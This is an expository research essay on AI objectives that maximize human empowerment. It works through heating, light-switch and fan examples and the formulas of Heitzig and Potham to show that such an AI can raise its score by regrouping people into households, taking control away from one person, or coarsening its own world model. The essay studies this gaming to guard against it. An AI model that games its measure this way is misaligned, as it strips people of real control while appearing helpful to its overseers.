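# How an AI That Maximizes Human Empowerment Could Gain by Changing Who Counts as One Agent

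## What it means to maximize empowerment, and for whom

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could change what happens next. Researchers introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for robots and simulated organisms. Later work applied the idea to people, proposing that an AI system could act to keep humans in control of as much as possible without anyone having to specify what those humans want. Such a system has to add up the control of everyone it serves, so it needs a list of who they are. The list could include families, firms or states as well as individuals, since groups can also control things. An AI that can influence which of these it counts, or how the people within a group relate to one another, may be able to raise its score without leaving anyone better off. So far this concern rests mostly on inferences from published formulas,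 and experiments bear on it only indirectly.

Suppose an assistant manages the heating in a flat that Ana and Ben share. Each bedroom has a heater with two settings, and each housemate controls their own. The assistant could accurately describe the flat as two people who each choose between two outcomes, or as one household that chooses among four, since the two heaters can be set in four combinations. Now suppose the assistant could install a central controller that offers eight combinations of settings but works only from Ana's phone. The household's number of possible outcomes would double from four to eight, while Ben's would fall from two to one. An assistant that counts households would install the controller, but one that counts people and gives extra weight to whoever has less control would not.

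### Control in bits

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the observation that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Counting the available actions would be a crude way to measure this, because several actions may have the same result, and the same action may not always have the same result. The paper instead uses a quantity from communication theory. It treats the agent's actions as the message sent, the world as the channel, and the agent's later situation as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, in bits.

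A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a person is in a corridor with k doors, each leading to a different room. Whoever later finds them in a room can tell which door they took, and so learns log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for two doors and 3 bits for eight. If the eight doors lead to only four rooms, two doors to each, the finder learns only 2 bits, because choosing between two doors to the same room doesn't change where the person ends up.

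Outcomes are rarely this dependable, and mutual information accounts for that by measuring the average number of bits that the outcome provides about the action. It equals the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Suppose a person chooses between two doors by tossing a coin, each door is meant to lead to a different room, and a fault in the building sends them to the wrong room one time in ten. Before the door is known, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the room. Knowing the door still leaves 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the building sent people to a random room whichever door they chose, the mutual information would be zero.

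Mutual information depends on habits, though. Somebody who always takes the first door reveals nothing by turning up in the first room. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce:

empowerment = max over p(a) of MI(A; S′)

Here A is the action (or a sequence of n actions), p(a) is the probability of each, S′ is the state n steps later, and MI is mutual information. Empowerment measures what a person could bring about, and the p(a) that achieves the maximum is used to calculate it, not to predict what anyone will do. A person with eight working doors therefore still has 3 bits even if they always use the same one. In the original definition, S′ was what the agent's own sensors register, so *Empowerment — an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as influence on the world combined with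 perception of that influence. Work on assistance mostly uses the state of the world itself, and so does the definition here.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Designers of AI assistants became interested in empowerment because its formula doesn't include a goal. In the usual approach, the assistant watches what a person does, infers their goal and helps them achieve it. This fails when the assistant considers the wrong candidate goals or has a poor model of how people act.

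*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to preserve themselves. A robot following those laws would have to understand words like "harm", which human lawyers still argue over, whereas empowerment needs no language. A robot that keeps a person's empowerment high has a reason to keep that person uninjured, since injured people can do less. Salge and Polani offered this as a heuristic and did not claim it was a complete ethics for robots.

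*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with real users. In its opening illustration, a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the person's goal guesses B and opens the wrong door. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

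In one of their simulations, a person at the centre of a grid was walled in by four blocks that an assistant could move. They estimated empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinct final states reachable from the current one. An assistant that inferred the person's goal freed them every time when it considered only two candidate goals, including the true one. When it considered every square, its success rate fell to 50 per cent because it sometimes left a block on the goal. The empowerment method succeeded in all 100 trials but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference at its best. People also succeeded more often in a user study with a spacecraft-landing game, where the assistant used the variance of the final states as a stand-in for empowerment that takes less computation.

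That stand-in works badly in complicated environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with effective empowerment, a quantity that a neural network can learn from experience. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the human's actions and future states under the way the human and the assistant actually behave, with no maximum over other ways of behaving. The paper tests it with simulated humans only, in Overcooked, a video game about cooking together in an awkward kitchen. In the most cramped layout, the simulated human scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a helper that moved at random, and 5 with the earlier method.

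All of these assistants served one person. Myers and colleagues call *whom* to empower a key consideration, and write that assuming a single human is equivalent to maximizing the empowerment of all the agents outside the assistant. Their formula can therefore treat a crowd as one agent without any change to the mathematics. Empowering only one member of the crowd can reduce what the others are able to do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of computer-generated environments. Empowerment is also harder to define for a group, because what one person's actions can achieve depends on what other people are doing at the same time. *Multi-Agent Empowerment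 and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

Capacity can be a misleading measure even when there is only one person to help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals and three time steps. The robot can block every goal and let the person use a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight options per step and 9 bits of capacity over the three steps. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the board and make all four goals attainable, which yields about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore chooses to block the goals. The case is artificial, but the gap grows without limit as switches and time steps are added, and real environments contain many details that people could affect but don't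 want to.

### Counting attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham had by then built a measure that includes goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents a first version, which describes power as, in effect, the number of goals a person can achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a fuller treatment. It builds the AI's objective in layers and supports each layer with axioms, conditions that Heitzig and Potham think any reasonable measure should meet.

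The bottom layer is capability, C, the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which Ben's room is warm. C equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise, it is the expected value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. If Ben would get a warm room in two steps with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.99, then C is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88. The AI estimates C for a wide set of possible goals, without guessing which one Ben has. Each estimate relies on a model of human behaviour that includes mistakes and habits.

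Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals g:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

From here on, *goal-attainment power* refers to this quantity. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as the person in front of k doors. Several of the axioms are modest, such as that renaming the goals or adding an unreachable one should not change a person's power. The logarithm comes from a stronger axiom, which requires that a person's power across two unrelated situations equal the sum of their power in each.

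The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability counts. Suppose one person can bring about either of two outcomes for certain, while another has four possible goals and a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever one they pursue. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂ (4 × ¼), which is 0. An axiom favouring dependable options requires ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham lean towards 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. With ζ = 2, a person has −log₂ k bits of power if k outcomes are equally likely whatever they do, and log₂ k bits if they have full control over which one occurs.

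Heitzig and Potham's measure, I, includes human error, so an assistant that maximizes it behaves differently from one that maximizes capacity. Adding options always increases capacity, as long as they lead to different results. But adding options can lower I, because people pick the wrong item more often from a long menu. Heitzig and Potham derive a best menu length of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β expresses how reliably the person picks what they want. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 items.

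Then comes the layer that adds people together. Present aggregate power, P, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with one term in the sum for each human. Two people with 1 bit each, at ξ = 1, contribute ½ + ½ = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so P = 0. That does not mean they are powerless. P is a net figure, and Heitzig and Potham suggest reading it, when it is negative, as a measure of disempowerment.

The parameter ξ (xi) governs aversion to inequality, as some values for Ana and Ben show.

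| Ana's power (bits) | Ben's power (bits) | P at ξ = 1 | P at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.001 | just below 0 |

Giving Ana a second bit raises the score as long as Ben keeps his. Moving Ben's only bit to Ana lowers the score, and no amount of extra power for Ana can restore it. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that raising k other people from 1 bit each to any level cannot make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. If the controller on Ana's phone left her with 3 bits of goal-attainment power and Ben with none, P would fall from 0 to −0.17 at ξ = 1.

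Heitzig and Potham chose such a strong aversion on purpose. Their main worry is that AI will disempower people, and in the 2025 version they say they do not want the system to concentrate power among a few people. Simply adding up everyone's bits would allow that if the winners gained more than the losers lost. In P, a person's weight shrinks towards zero as their power grows, so the objective is most sensitive to those who have the least. They concede that this may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that each individual has certain minimal rights.

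The AI's full objective combines the values of P at all future moments. It gives distant moments less weight and penalizes both dips in P and uncertainty about how things will turn out. The AI favours actions with higher scores but does not always choose the highest-scoring one. This "soft" maximization is a precaution, because the measure almost certainly omits some aspects of power, and an AI that always maximized its score could drive those to bad values.

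The proofs show that anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept formulas of this form, except for a few parameters and some choices made for simplicity. They don't show that an AI with this objective would behave well outside the paper's small worked examples, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

### What counts as one

The sum in P runs over "humans", so the formula requires a list of who counts as one. Heitzig and Potham take this list as given, but remark near the end that identifying who counts as human is likely to become a problem in very large settings. Their individualism axiom makes P depend only on the power of single persons. A footnote mentions an alternative in which any group of people would have a collective power, based on goals its members could attain together, and P would depend on the power of all such groups.

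A *unit* is whatever an objective counts as one holder of control. It can be a person, a person together with their tools, a family, a firm or a state. The *agent boundary* separates the parts of the world that belong to a unit from its surroundings. A *partition* divides the people under consideration into units so that each person belongs to exactly one. Ana and Ben can be partitioned in two ways, as two single people or as one household. Three people can be partitioned in five ways, and ten people in 115,975. Heitzig and Potham's objective uses the partition in which each person is a separate unit. Their footnote describes a looser grouping than a partition, because each person would belong to many groups at once. The *aggregate* is the formula, such as P, that combines the control of all the units into a single score.

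An agent's measured empowerment depends on where its boundary is drawn. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The choice is worth 0 bits if only the page counts as the outcome, since both actions have the same result, but 1 bit if the outcome includes the feeling of one's own hand moving. They also observed that an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a place where its actions have clearer effects, or by modifying its own sensors and actuators. Their experiments covered only the second method, using empowerment to guide the simulated evolution of sensors and actuators. By this standard, an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. The paper that introduced empowerment therefore already treated the boundary as something to optimize.

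A partition can change in two ways. *Relabelling* changes which units are counted but not what each person can do. Switching from "Ana and Ben" to "the household" is relabelling because the heaters and their settings stay the same. *Restructuring* changes how people actually depend on, coordinate with or are cut off from one another, which changes their measured control. Putting the controller on Ana's phone is restructuring because Ben can no longer heat his own room.

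A higher score from relabelling alone benefits nobody, since nobody can do anything they couldn't do before. Restructuring is harder to judge. A shared calendar that stops Ana and Ben from needing the kitchen at the same hour also changes how they coordinate, and they would probably be glad of it. A ban on all restructuring would rule out a lot of ordinary help. Relabelling and restructuring can also happen together if the AI has to infer who counts as one agent from data, such as how closely people's behaviour is correlated. Once Ana's phone runs both heaters, the AI might well count one household where it previously counted two people.

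## How grouping people differently changes the total

When an AI counts Ana and Ben as one household, two independent units with 1 bit each become one unit with 2 bits. Whether this changes the score depends on which formula combines the units' empowerment. The papers that propose these formulas don't work through this case, so the figures below are calculations from the formulas.

| Aggregate | Ana and Ben as two units | The household as one unit | Higher score |
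|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | household |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | household |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | 1.41 | two people |
| P at ξ = 1 | 0 | 2 | household |

Only the plain sum is *merge-neutral*, meaning that its value stays the same when independent units merge into one. The mean doubles because the same 2 bits are divided by one unit instead of two. The minimum doubles because it depends only on the weakest unit, which now has 2 bits instead of 1. The sum of square roots favours equality, since each extra bit a unit has adds less than the one before, so it falls when the household replaces its members.

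The change in P is large compared with what ordinary help could achieve. To raise P from 0 to 2 while still counting two people, the AI would have to give Ana and Ben 3 bits each, or eight dependable options each instead of two. Changing ξ doesn't remove the gain, because the score goes from ξ − 1 to 2ξ.

The effect grows with the size of the group. At ξ = 1, ten separate people with 1 bit each have a P of −2.32. Counting them as five pairs gives −0.32, as two blocs of five gives 4, and as a single bloc gives 10. For ten separate people to reach a P of 10, each would need 10,240 dependable options.

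Merging also hides inequality. The central controller that leaves Ana with 3 bits and Ben with none lowers P if they are listed as two people, but raises it from 2 to 3 if they are listed as one household. This is because the formula penalizes inequality between units but not within them.

### What a unit with no control contributes

The sum of square roots and P are both averse to inequality, but the sum of square roots is higher when the household is split, while P is higher when it is merged. Treating the merger as two steps shows why. First, Ben gives his bit to Ana, so that one unit has 2 bits and the other has none. Then Ben's empty unit disappears from the list.

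The first step lowers both scores, as it should under any formula that penalizes inequality. The sum of square roots falls from 2 to 1.41, and P falls from 0 to −0.32. The second step, removing the unit with no control, leaves the sum of square roots unchanged because √0 is 0. But it raises P from −0.32 to 2, because a unit with no control adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, and a larger sum lowers P.

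The same reasoning covers other amounts of control. Let f(I) be the contribution of a unit with I bits, which is √I in one formula and −2^(−ξI) in the other. (P then takes a logarithm, which doesn't affect which of two groupings scores higher.) If each extra bit adds less than the one before, the first step, moving all the control to one unit, lowers the total whenever both units had some control. If f(0) is zero or more, the second step, removing the empty unit, can't make up for that loss, so splitting gives a higher total. In P, f(0) is −1, so the second step adds exactly 1. For units with x and y bits, the first step subtracts (1 − 2^(−ξx))(1 − 2^(−ξy)). If neither unit has negative power, this is less than 1, so merging two independent units always raises P.

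Heitzig and Potham give people with no control a negative contribution because of an axiom they call disempowerment focus, which requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. A person's contribution must then approach zero as their power grows without limit, and anyone with less power must lower P. They chose the opposite convention for goals, so adding an unreachable goal leaves a person's power unchanged. Their model fixes the set of people from the start, so the convention for people has no side effects there. If the set could change, removing Ben from it would by itself raise P from 0 to 1.

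A different constant would reverse the incentive without affecting any decision about a fixed group. Suppose each person contributes c − 2^(−ξI). With two people on the list, this adds 2c to the total whatever the AI does, so the AI ranks its options as before. But the constant matters once the number of units can change. With c = 1 and ξ = 1, Ana and Ben contribute ½ each when counted separately, for a total of 1, while the household contributes only ¾, so the AI gets a higher total by splitting the household.

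With c = ¾, the two groupings tie at ½, but only for people with particular amounts of control. Two people with half a bit each would contribute 0.09 when separate and 0.25 when merged, while two people with 2 bits each would contribute 1 when separate and 0.69 when merged. An AI using this constant would therefore have a reason to merge people who have little control and separate those who have more. Population ethics asks how to compare populations of different sizes. Heitzig and Potham expect its problems to arise in very large settings, but this one arises with only two people.

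### Why an inequality-averse score can't be merge-neutral

No choice of constant makes P merge-neutral, and the difficulty isn't peculiar to P. Consider any score of the form

S = F(Σ f(I))

where f turns each unit's control into a contribution and F turns the total of the contributions into a score. Suppose that F and f are continuous and strictly increasing, and that they stay the same however many units there are. Heitzig and Potham prove that the first five of their axioms for P force an aggregate into this form. They don't discuss merge-neutrality, but the consequences follow in a few lines.

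If merging independent units with x and y bits never changes the score, then F(f(x + y)) = F(f(x) + f(y)). Since F is strictly increasing, it can't give two different totals the same score, so

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all x and y. Setting both to zero gives f(0) = 0. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that 3 bits contribute three times as much as 1 bit, that half a bit contributes half as much, and so on for every fraction. Continuity extends this to the numbers between fractions. So f(I) = cI for some constant c, and the score depends only on the total number of bits.

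Such a score can't be averse to inequality. Suppose one person has 3 bits and another has 1, and the AI moves a bit from the first to the second. The total is still 4, so the score doesn't change. Heitzig and Potham require it to rise, under a form of strict inequality aversion known as the Pigou–Dalton principle. Merge-neutrality also conflicts with their disempowerment focus axiom, which requires contributions to level off at zero, because cI grows without limit.

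The conclusion holds even without F, f or continuity, as long as the score depends only on how much control each unit has. The mean and the minimum also meet this condition. Two units with 3 bits and 1 bit merge into a unit with 4 bits, and so do two units with 2 bits each. A merge-neutral score must therefore give both pairs the same value as a single 4-bit unit, so the equal pair can't score higher.

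One option is to give up inequality aversion and use the plain sum. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this with simulated people on a grid. They first trained assistants to maximize one user's empowerment, and in 106 of 110 layouts these assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment. An assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The user achieved fewer goals as a result. The plain sum gives the bystander only limited protection, since it still rewards an action that gives the user 2 bits of empowerment and takes 1 from the bystander.

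Another option is to let the score depend on how many people a unit contains, so that a household of m people with I bits counts as m people with I/m bits each. The merged household then has a P of 0 at ξ = 1, the same as Ana and Ben separately, so merging people with equal control no longer raises P. Merging people with unequal control still does. If Ana has 3 bits and Ben has none, P is −0.17 when they are separate and 0.5 when they are together, because half of Ana's control is counted as Ben's. The AI also has to know who the individual people are to count them, and if it knows that, it could score them individually. Scoring every possible coalition at once, as Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote, would avoid the need to choose a partition.

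### When two people affect the same outcome

Merging people into one agent leaves the plain sum unchanged only if their choices don't interfere with one another. Ana's heater has no effect on Ben's room, but much of what people control is shared, and the formula for capacity doesn't settle whether to treat them as one agent or two. Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Empowerment* that one can always write several actuators, the parts with which an agent acts, as a single actuator. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, start from the observation that two agents acting on the same environment jointly affect its next state, just as one agent's two actuators do. The same simplified model describes both cases.

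Suppose the light on the stairs has a switch at the top, which Ana uses, and a switch at the bottom, which Ben uses. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin and Ana can't see the result, then whatever Ana does, the light has a 50 per cent chance of being on, so she has 0 bits of control over it. If Ana also tosses a coin, the same reasoning gives Ben 0 bits. But the two switches together determine the light, so the household has 1 bit. Counting Ana and Ben as one agent therefore raises even the plain sum from 0 bits to 1.

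The gap is wider with goal-attainment power. Ana can attain each of two goals, light on and light off, with probability ½. At ζ = 2, and ignoring the discount for delay, her power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. Ben's is also −1 bit and the household's is 1 bit, so treating Ana and Ben as one agent raises the total from −2 bits to 1 bit.

The household's bit is real in the sense that the two switches together determine whether the light is on. But Ana and Ben can use it to get the light they want only if at least one of them knows what the other is doing. Helping them coordinate changes their situation and gives them something useful, but the AI would record the same gain if it only relabeled them as one household, which helps neither of them.

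Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose the kitchen has an extractor fan with two switches, both currently off, and the fan runs if either is on (an OR relation). If the AI measures Ana's control while assuming that Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana can choose whether the fan runs, so she has 1 bit. Ben has 1 bit by the same reasoning, and the sum is 2. But the fan has only two states, so the household has 1 bit. A plain sum is therefore higher when the AI counts Ana and Ben separately, because it counts the same bit twice. P is still higher for the household, at 1 compared with 0 for the two people when ξ = 1.

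The two devices differ less than these results suggest, because much of the contrast comes from what the AI assumes about the other person. If Ana and Ben can see each other's switches on the stairs, each of them can choose whether the light is on, so each has 1 bit and counting them separately gives a higher total. If Ben sets his fan switch by tossing a coin that Ana can't see, Ana can make sure the fan runs but not that it stays off, and her capacity is 0.32 bits. If the AI makes the same assumption about Ana when calculating Ben's capacity, their sum is 0.64 bits, and merging the two people gives a higher total.

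### Control over continuous quantities

Most things that people control have more than two states. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a dial that affects the temperature of the living room, and the temperature also depends on the weather. Each dial can vary the temperature with a variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) of 3, and the weather adds random variation with a variance of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve, the capacity is

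½ log₂ (1 + signal/noise)

bits. Cioffi (2026), in *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region*, gives this formula in a general form that also covers signals with many dimensions.

If the AI treats Ben's dial as noise, Ana has a signal of 3 against noise of 3 + 1, which gives ½ log₂ 1.75, or 0.40 bits. Ben also has 0.40 bits. The household has a signal of 6 against noise of 1, which gives ½ log₂ 7, or 1.40 bits, so merging raises the plain sum from 0.81 to 1.40 bits. If Ana and Ben each know where the other's dial is, only the weather counts as noise. Each then has ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, so splitting the household raises the total from 1.40 to 2 bits.

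The figure of 1.40 assumes that Ana and Ben set their dials independently, as separate senders do in Cioffi's model. If they always turned the dials together, their effects would reinforce each other, raising the combined signal's variance from 6 to 12 and the household's capacity to ½ log₂ 13, or 1.85 bits. So an AI that counts them as one household also needs to know whether they coordinate.

In another case, two housemates each have a switch that adds one speed to a fan, so the fan can be off, slow or fast. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) works out the equivalent communication problem, in which two people send signals that add together. Each sender can convey 0.5 bits when the other's signal is unknown and 1 bit when it is known. Capdepuy and colleagues calculate a combined capacity of 1.5 bits if the two choose independently and 1.58 bits if they coordinate.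 Coordination helps because housemates who each tossed a coin would get the slow speed half the time. By choosing the same setting more often, they can make all three speeds equally likely.

The table compares these cases. The first two columns of figures show Ana's bits plus Ben's, and the last two show the bits for the household as one unit.

| Shared outcome | Separate, other's choice unknown | Separate, other's choice known | Household, independent choices | Household, coordinated choices |
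|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bedroom heaters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Light on the stairs (XOR) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Extractor fan (OR) | 0.64 | 2, if the other switch is off | 1 | 1 |
| Fan with two speeds | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Living-room temperature | 0.81 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.85 |

Except for the heaters, the household's total falls between the two totals for separate people. The reason is an identity called the chain rule. When Ana and Ben choose independently, the information the outcome gives about both choices equals the information it gives about Ana's choice when Ben's is unknown, plus the information it gives about Ben's choice when Ana's is known. For the temperature, that is 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40. Knowing Ben's independent choice can't make the outcome less informative about Ana's. So for any given way of choosing, the household's control is at least the total for separate people when each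 person's control is measured with the other's choice unknown, and at most the total when the other's choice is known.

With the chain rule, the parts can also be made to add up by crediting Ana with 0.40 bits and Ben with 1.00, but the reverse would be just as valid. Averaging the two assignments gives each person 0.70, and one index of voting power divides credit among voters in the same way. These shares always sum to the capacity of everyone taken together, however the AI groups them. An AI maximizing that sum has no reason to prefer one grouping to another, but also no reason to care how control is distributed.

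An inequality-averse aggregate adds a further bias, whose direction depends on the formula. If the capacities in the table replace goal-attainment power in P, merging raises the total in every row, whatever the AI assumes about the other person's choice. With the sum of square roots, splitting raises the total in almost every case if the household's members choose independently. The one exception is the light on the stairs with the other switch unknown, where merging raises the total because two separate people score 0 and the household scores above 0.

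### Which assumptions researchers have used

Published methods often treat other people's choices as unknown. Yang and colleagues estimate one person's empowerment by having everyone else move at random, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the actions of other agents as noise. If an AI using such an estimate could choose which people to count as one agent, a plain sum would reward it for merging people who get in each other's way. Neither paper gives the AI that choice. Heitzig and Potham instead average over the goals that other people might have, using a model of how those people behave, so their result depends on how predictable other people are in that model.

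The assumption may also affect how an assistant behaves when the units are fixed. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues let the assistant freeze the bystander for three time steps. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for assistants that maximized the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximizing assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander because their calculations already allowed for random movement. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the two kinds of assistant also had different objectives.

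How much people interfere with one another can change quickly. Capdepuy and colleagues modelled two agents in a corridor, each of which could step left, step right or stay still, but couldn't enter a tile the other occupied. With two empty tiles between them, the pair had a capacity of 3.17 bits, the same as two independent agents with three options each, and coordination added nothing. With one empty tile between them, the capacity was 2.92 bits without coordination and 3 with it. When they stood next to each other, it was 2.5 bits without coordination and 2.58 with it. A plain sum can therefore be merge-neutral when two people are well apart, but stop being merge-neutral when one of them takes a step.

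Capdepuy and colleagues examined about 1.5 million simple channels, in which two agents each had two actions and there were four possible outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the pair's capacity. They found no exceptions with other numbers of actions and outcomes, but their search was numerical and doesn't prove that the limit always holds.

The name "joint empowerment" doesn't make clear whether people are counted separately or as one unit. Yang and colleagues use it for the sum of two people's empowerment and credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That earlier paper, which is about training software agents to cooperate, uses the name for the capacity of a single channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state of the world. Van der Heiden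 and colleagues describe this as the empowerment of the group "if seen as a single organism". Both versions give 2 bits for Ana and Ben's bedroom heaters, but for the light on the stairs, the sum gives 0 bits and the single channel gives 1.

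## When the AI has a reason to change the units

A formula that ranks a household above its two members does no harm until the AI starts counting the household instead of the members. The AI's own actions might bring that about. The argument that it would have a reason to do so has five premises:

1. The AI's score depends on how much control each unit has.
2. To score a possible state of the world, the AI reads the units from its own model of that state.
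3. The AI's actions can change which units the model contains.
4. Some of these changes raise the score more cheaply than giving people more options.
5. An AI that searches for high scores will find these changes.

The first premise holds for every aggregate considered so far, though a plain sum stays the same no matter how the AI groups people who don't interfere with one another. The other four premises depend on how the system works. No known experiment tests the whole argument, but published formulas, existing systems and a few experiments are relevant to individual premises.

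### A path through the units

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether an AI has a reason to influence something. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the AI's decision, another is the score it maximizes, and the rest are other relevant variables. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may be able to get more reward by changing those opinions. For instance, it might choose posts that stir strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

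This is called an instrumental control incentive. Let D be the decision, X something that D affects, and U the score. Let U(X_d) be the score if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the other effects of D stayed the same. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of deciding, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected value of U.

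Suppose the heating assistant maximizes P at ξ = 1, and its model treats people who share a controller as one household. It can leave the heaters alone or install the central controller on Ana's phone. Without the controller, it counts two people with 1 bit each, and P is 0. With the controller, it counts one household with 3 bits, and P is 3, so it installs the controller. We can test for an incentive on the units by keeping the controller in place but counting the units as they would have been without it. Ana then has 3 bits and Ben has none, and P is −0.17 instead of 3. Because of this difference, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the units.

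The controller lowers the score from 0 to −0.17 by changing what Ana and Ben can do, and raises it from −0.17 to 3 by changing the units. The assistant gains from taking away Ben's control of his heating only because of how it then counts him.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an AI can have this kind of incentive to change a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its score. For the units, this means that the AI's decision can affect the boundary between one agent and another, and that the boundary can affect the score. Removing either link removes the incentive, whatever the numbers in the model are. In the recommender example, they break the link to the score by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. A designer could try to protect the units in a similar way, for example by calculating the score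 from a list of agents that the AI can't alter.

The method doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires the designer to know what causes what. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. This last limit matters here because a diagram with one node for Ana's control and another for Ben's fixes the units in advance. The heating example avoids the problem by treating the partition as another variable, which works as long as Ana and Ben can still be identified however they are grouped.

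A path in the diagram means that the AI could have an incentive to change the units. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an AI lacks such an incentive but never that it has one. Showing that the incentive exists takes numbers, like those for Ana's controller. The paper also treats the AI's reward function as part of the environment, so an action at one step can change how the AI earns its reward at the next. Units that change over time can be modeled the same way, since a partition that the AI reads afresh at every step would occupy the same position in the diagram as the reward function.

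### Where the AI gets its list

Heitzig and Potham's objective uses a list of people given in advance, so nothing the AI does can add a person to the list, remove one or combine two into one.

This question doesn't arise for assistants that serve one person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune language models to help a person while leaving important decisions to that person. On difficult coding problems, the method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The method learns from existing text and counts only one human, so the model has no grouping to choose.

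Designers also choose by hand which parts of the world count as outcomes. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, and measured it only over what the agent was carrying. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with precise control over its health would also be good at lowering it. They warn that without such limits, an agent may reach high empowerment by disturbing unimportant things it can control.

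Supplying a list of people is harder outside a closed setting. A household robot receives images and sounds and has to use its model to infer which of them come from Ben. Even if Ben's name is on a permanent list, the robot has to determine whether he is alive and whether a message from his account is really his. In Heitzig and Potham's scheme, the AI calculates everyone's power from models that are updated with new observations of the environment. Because the AI's actions change the environment, they can also affect how it later measures people. Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so to wishful thinking.

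The level of detail in the AI's model can change a person's measured power even when the list of people is fixed. Heitzig and Potham describe a variant in which every possible state of the world is a goal, so that nobody has to choose the goals. Suppose the model records only whether Ben's heater is on or off. He can bring about either state with certainty, so his power is 1 bit. Now suppose the model also records whether a neighbour's light is on, which to Ben is as random as a coin toss. There are now four states, and he can attain whichever he wants with probability ½. At ζ = 2, and ignoring delay and the state he starts in, his power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Ben can do the same things as before, but his measured power has fallen by 1 bit. An AI that could influence its own model's level of detail would raise the score by leaving out the neighbour's light.

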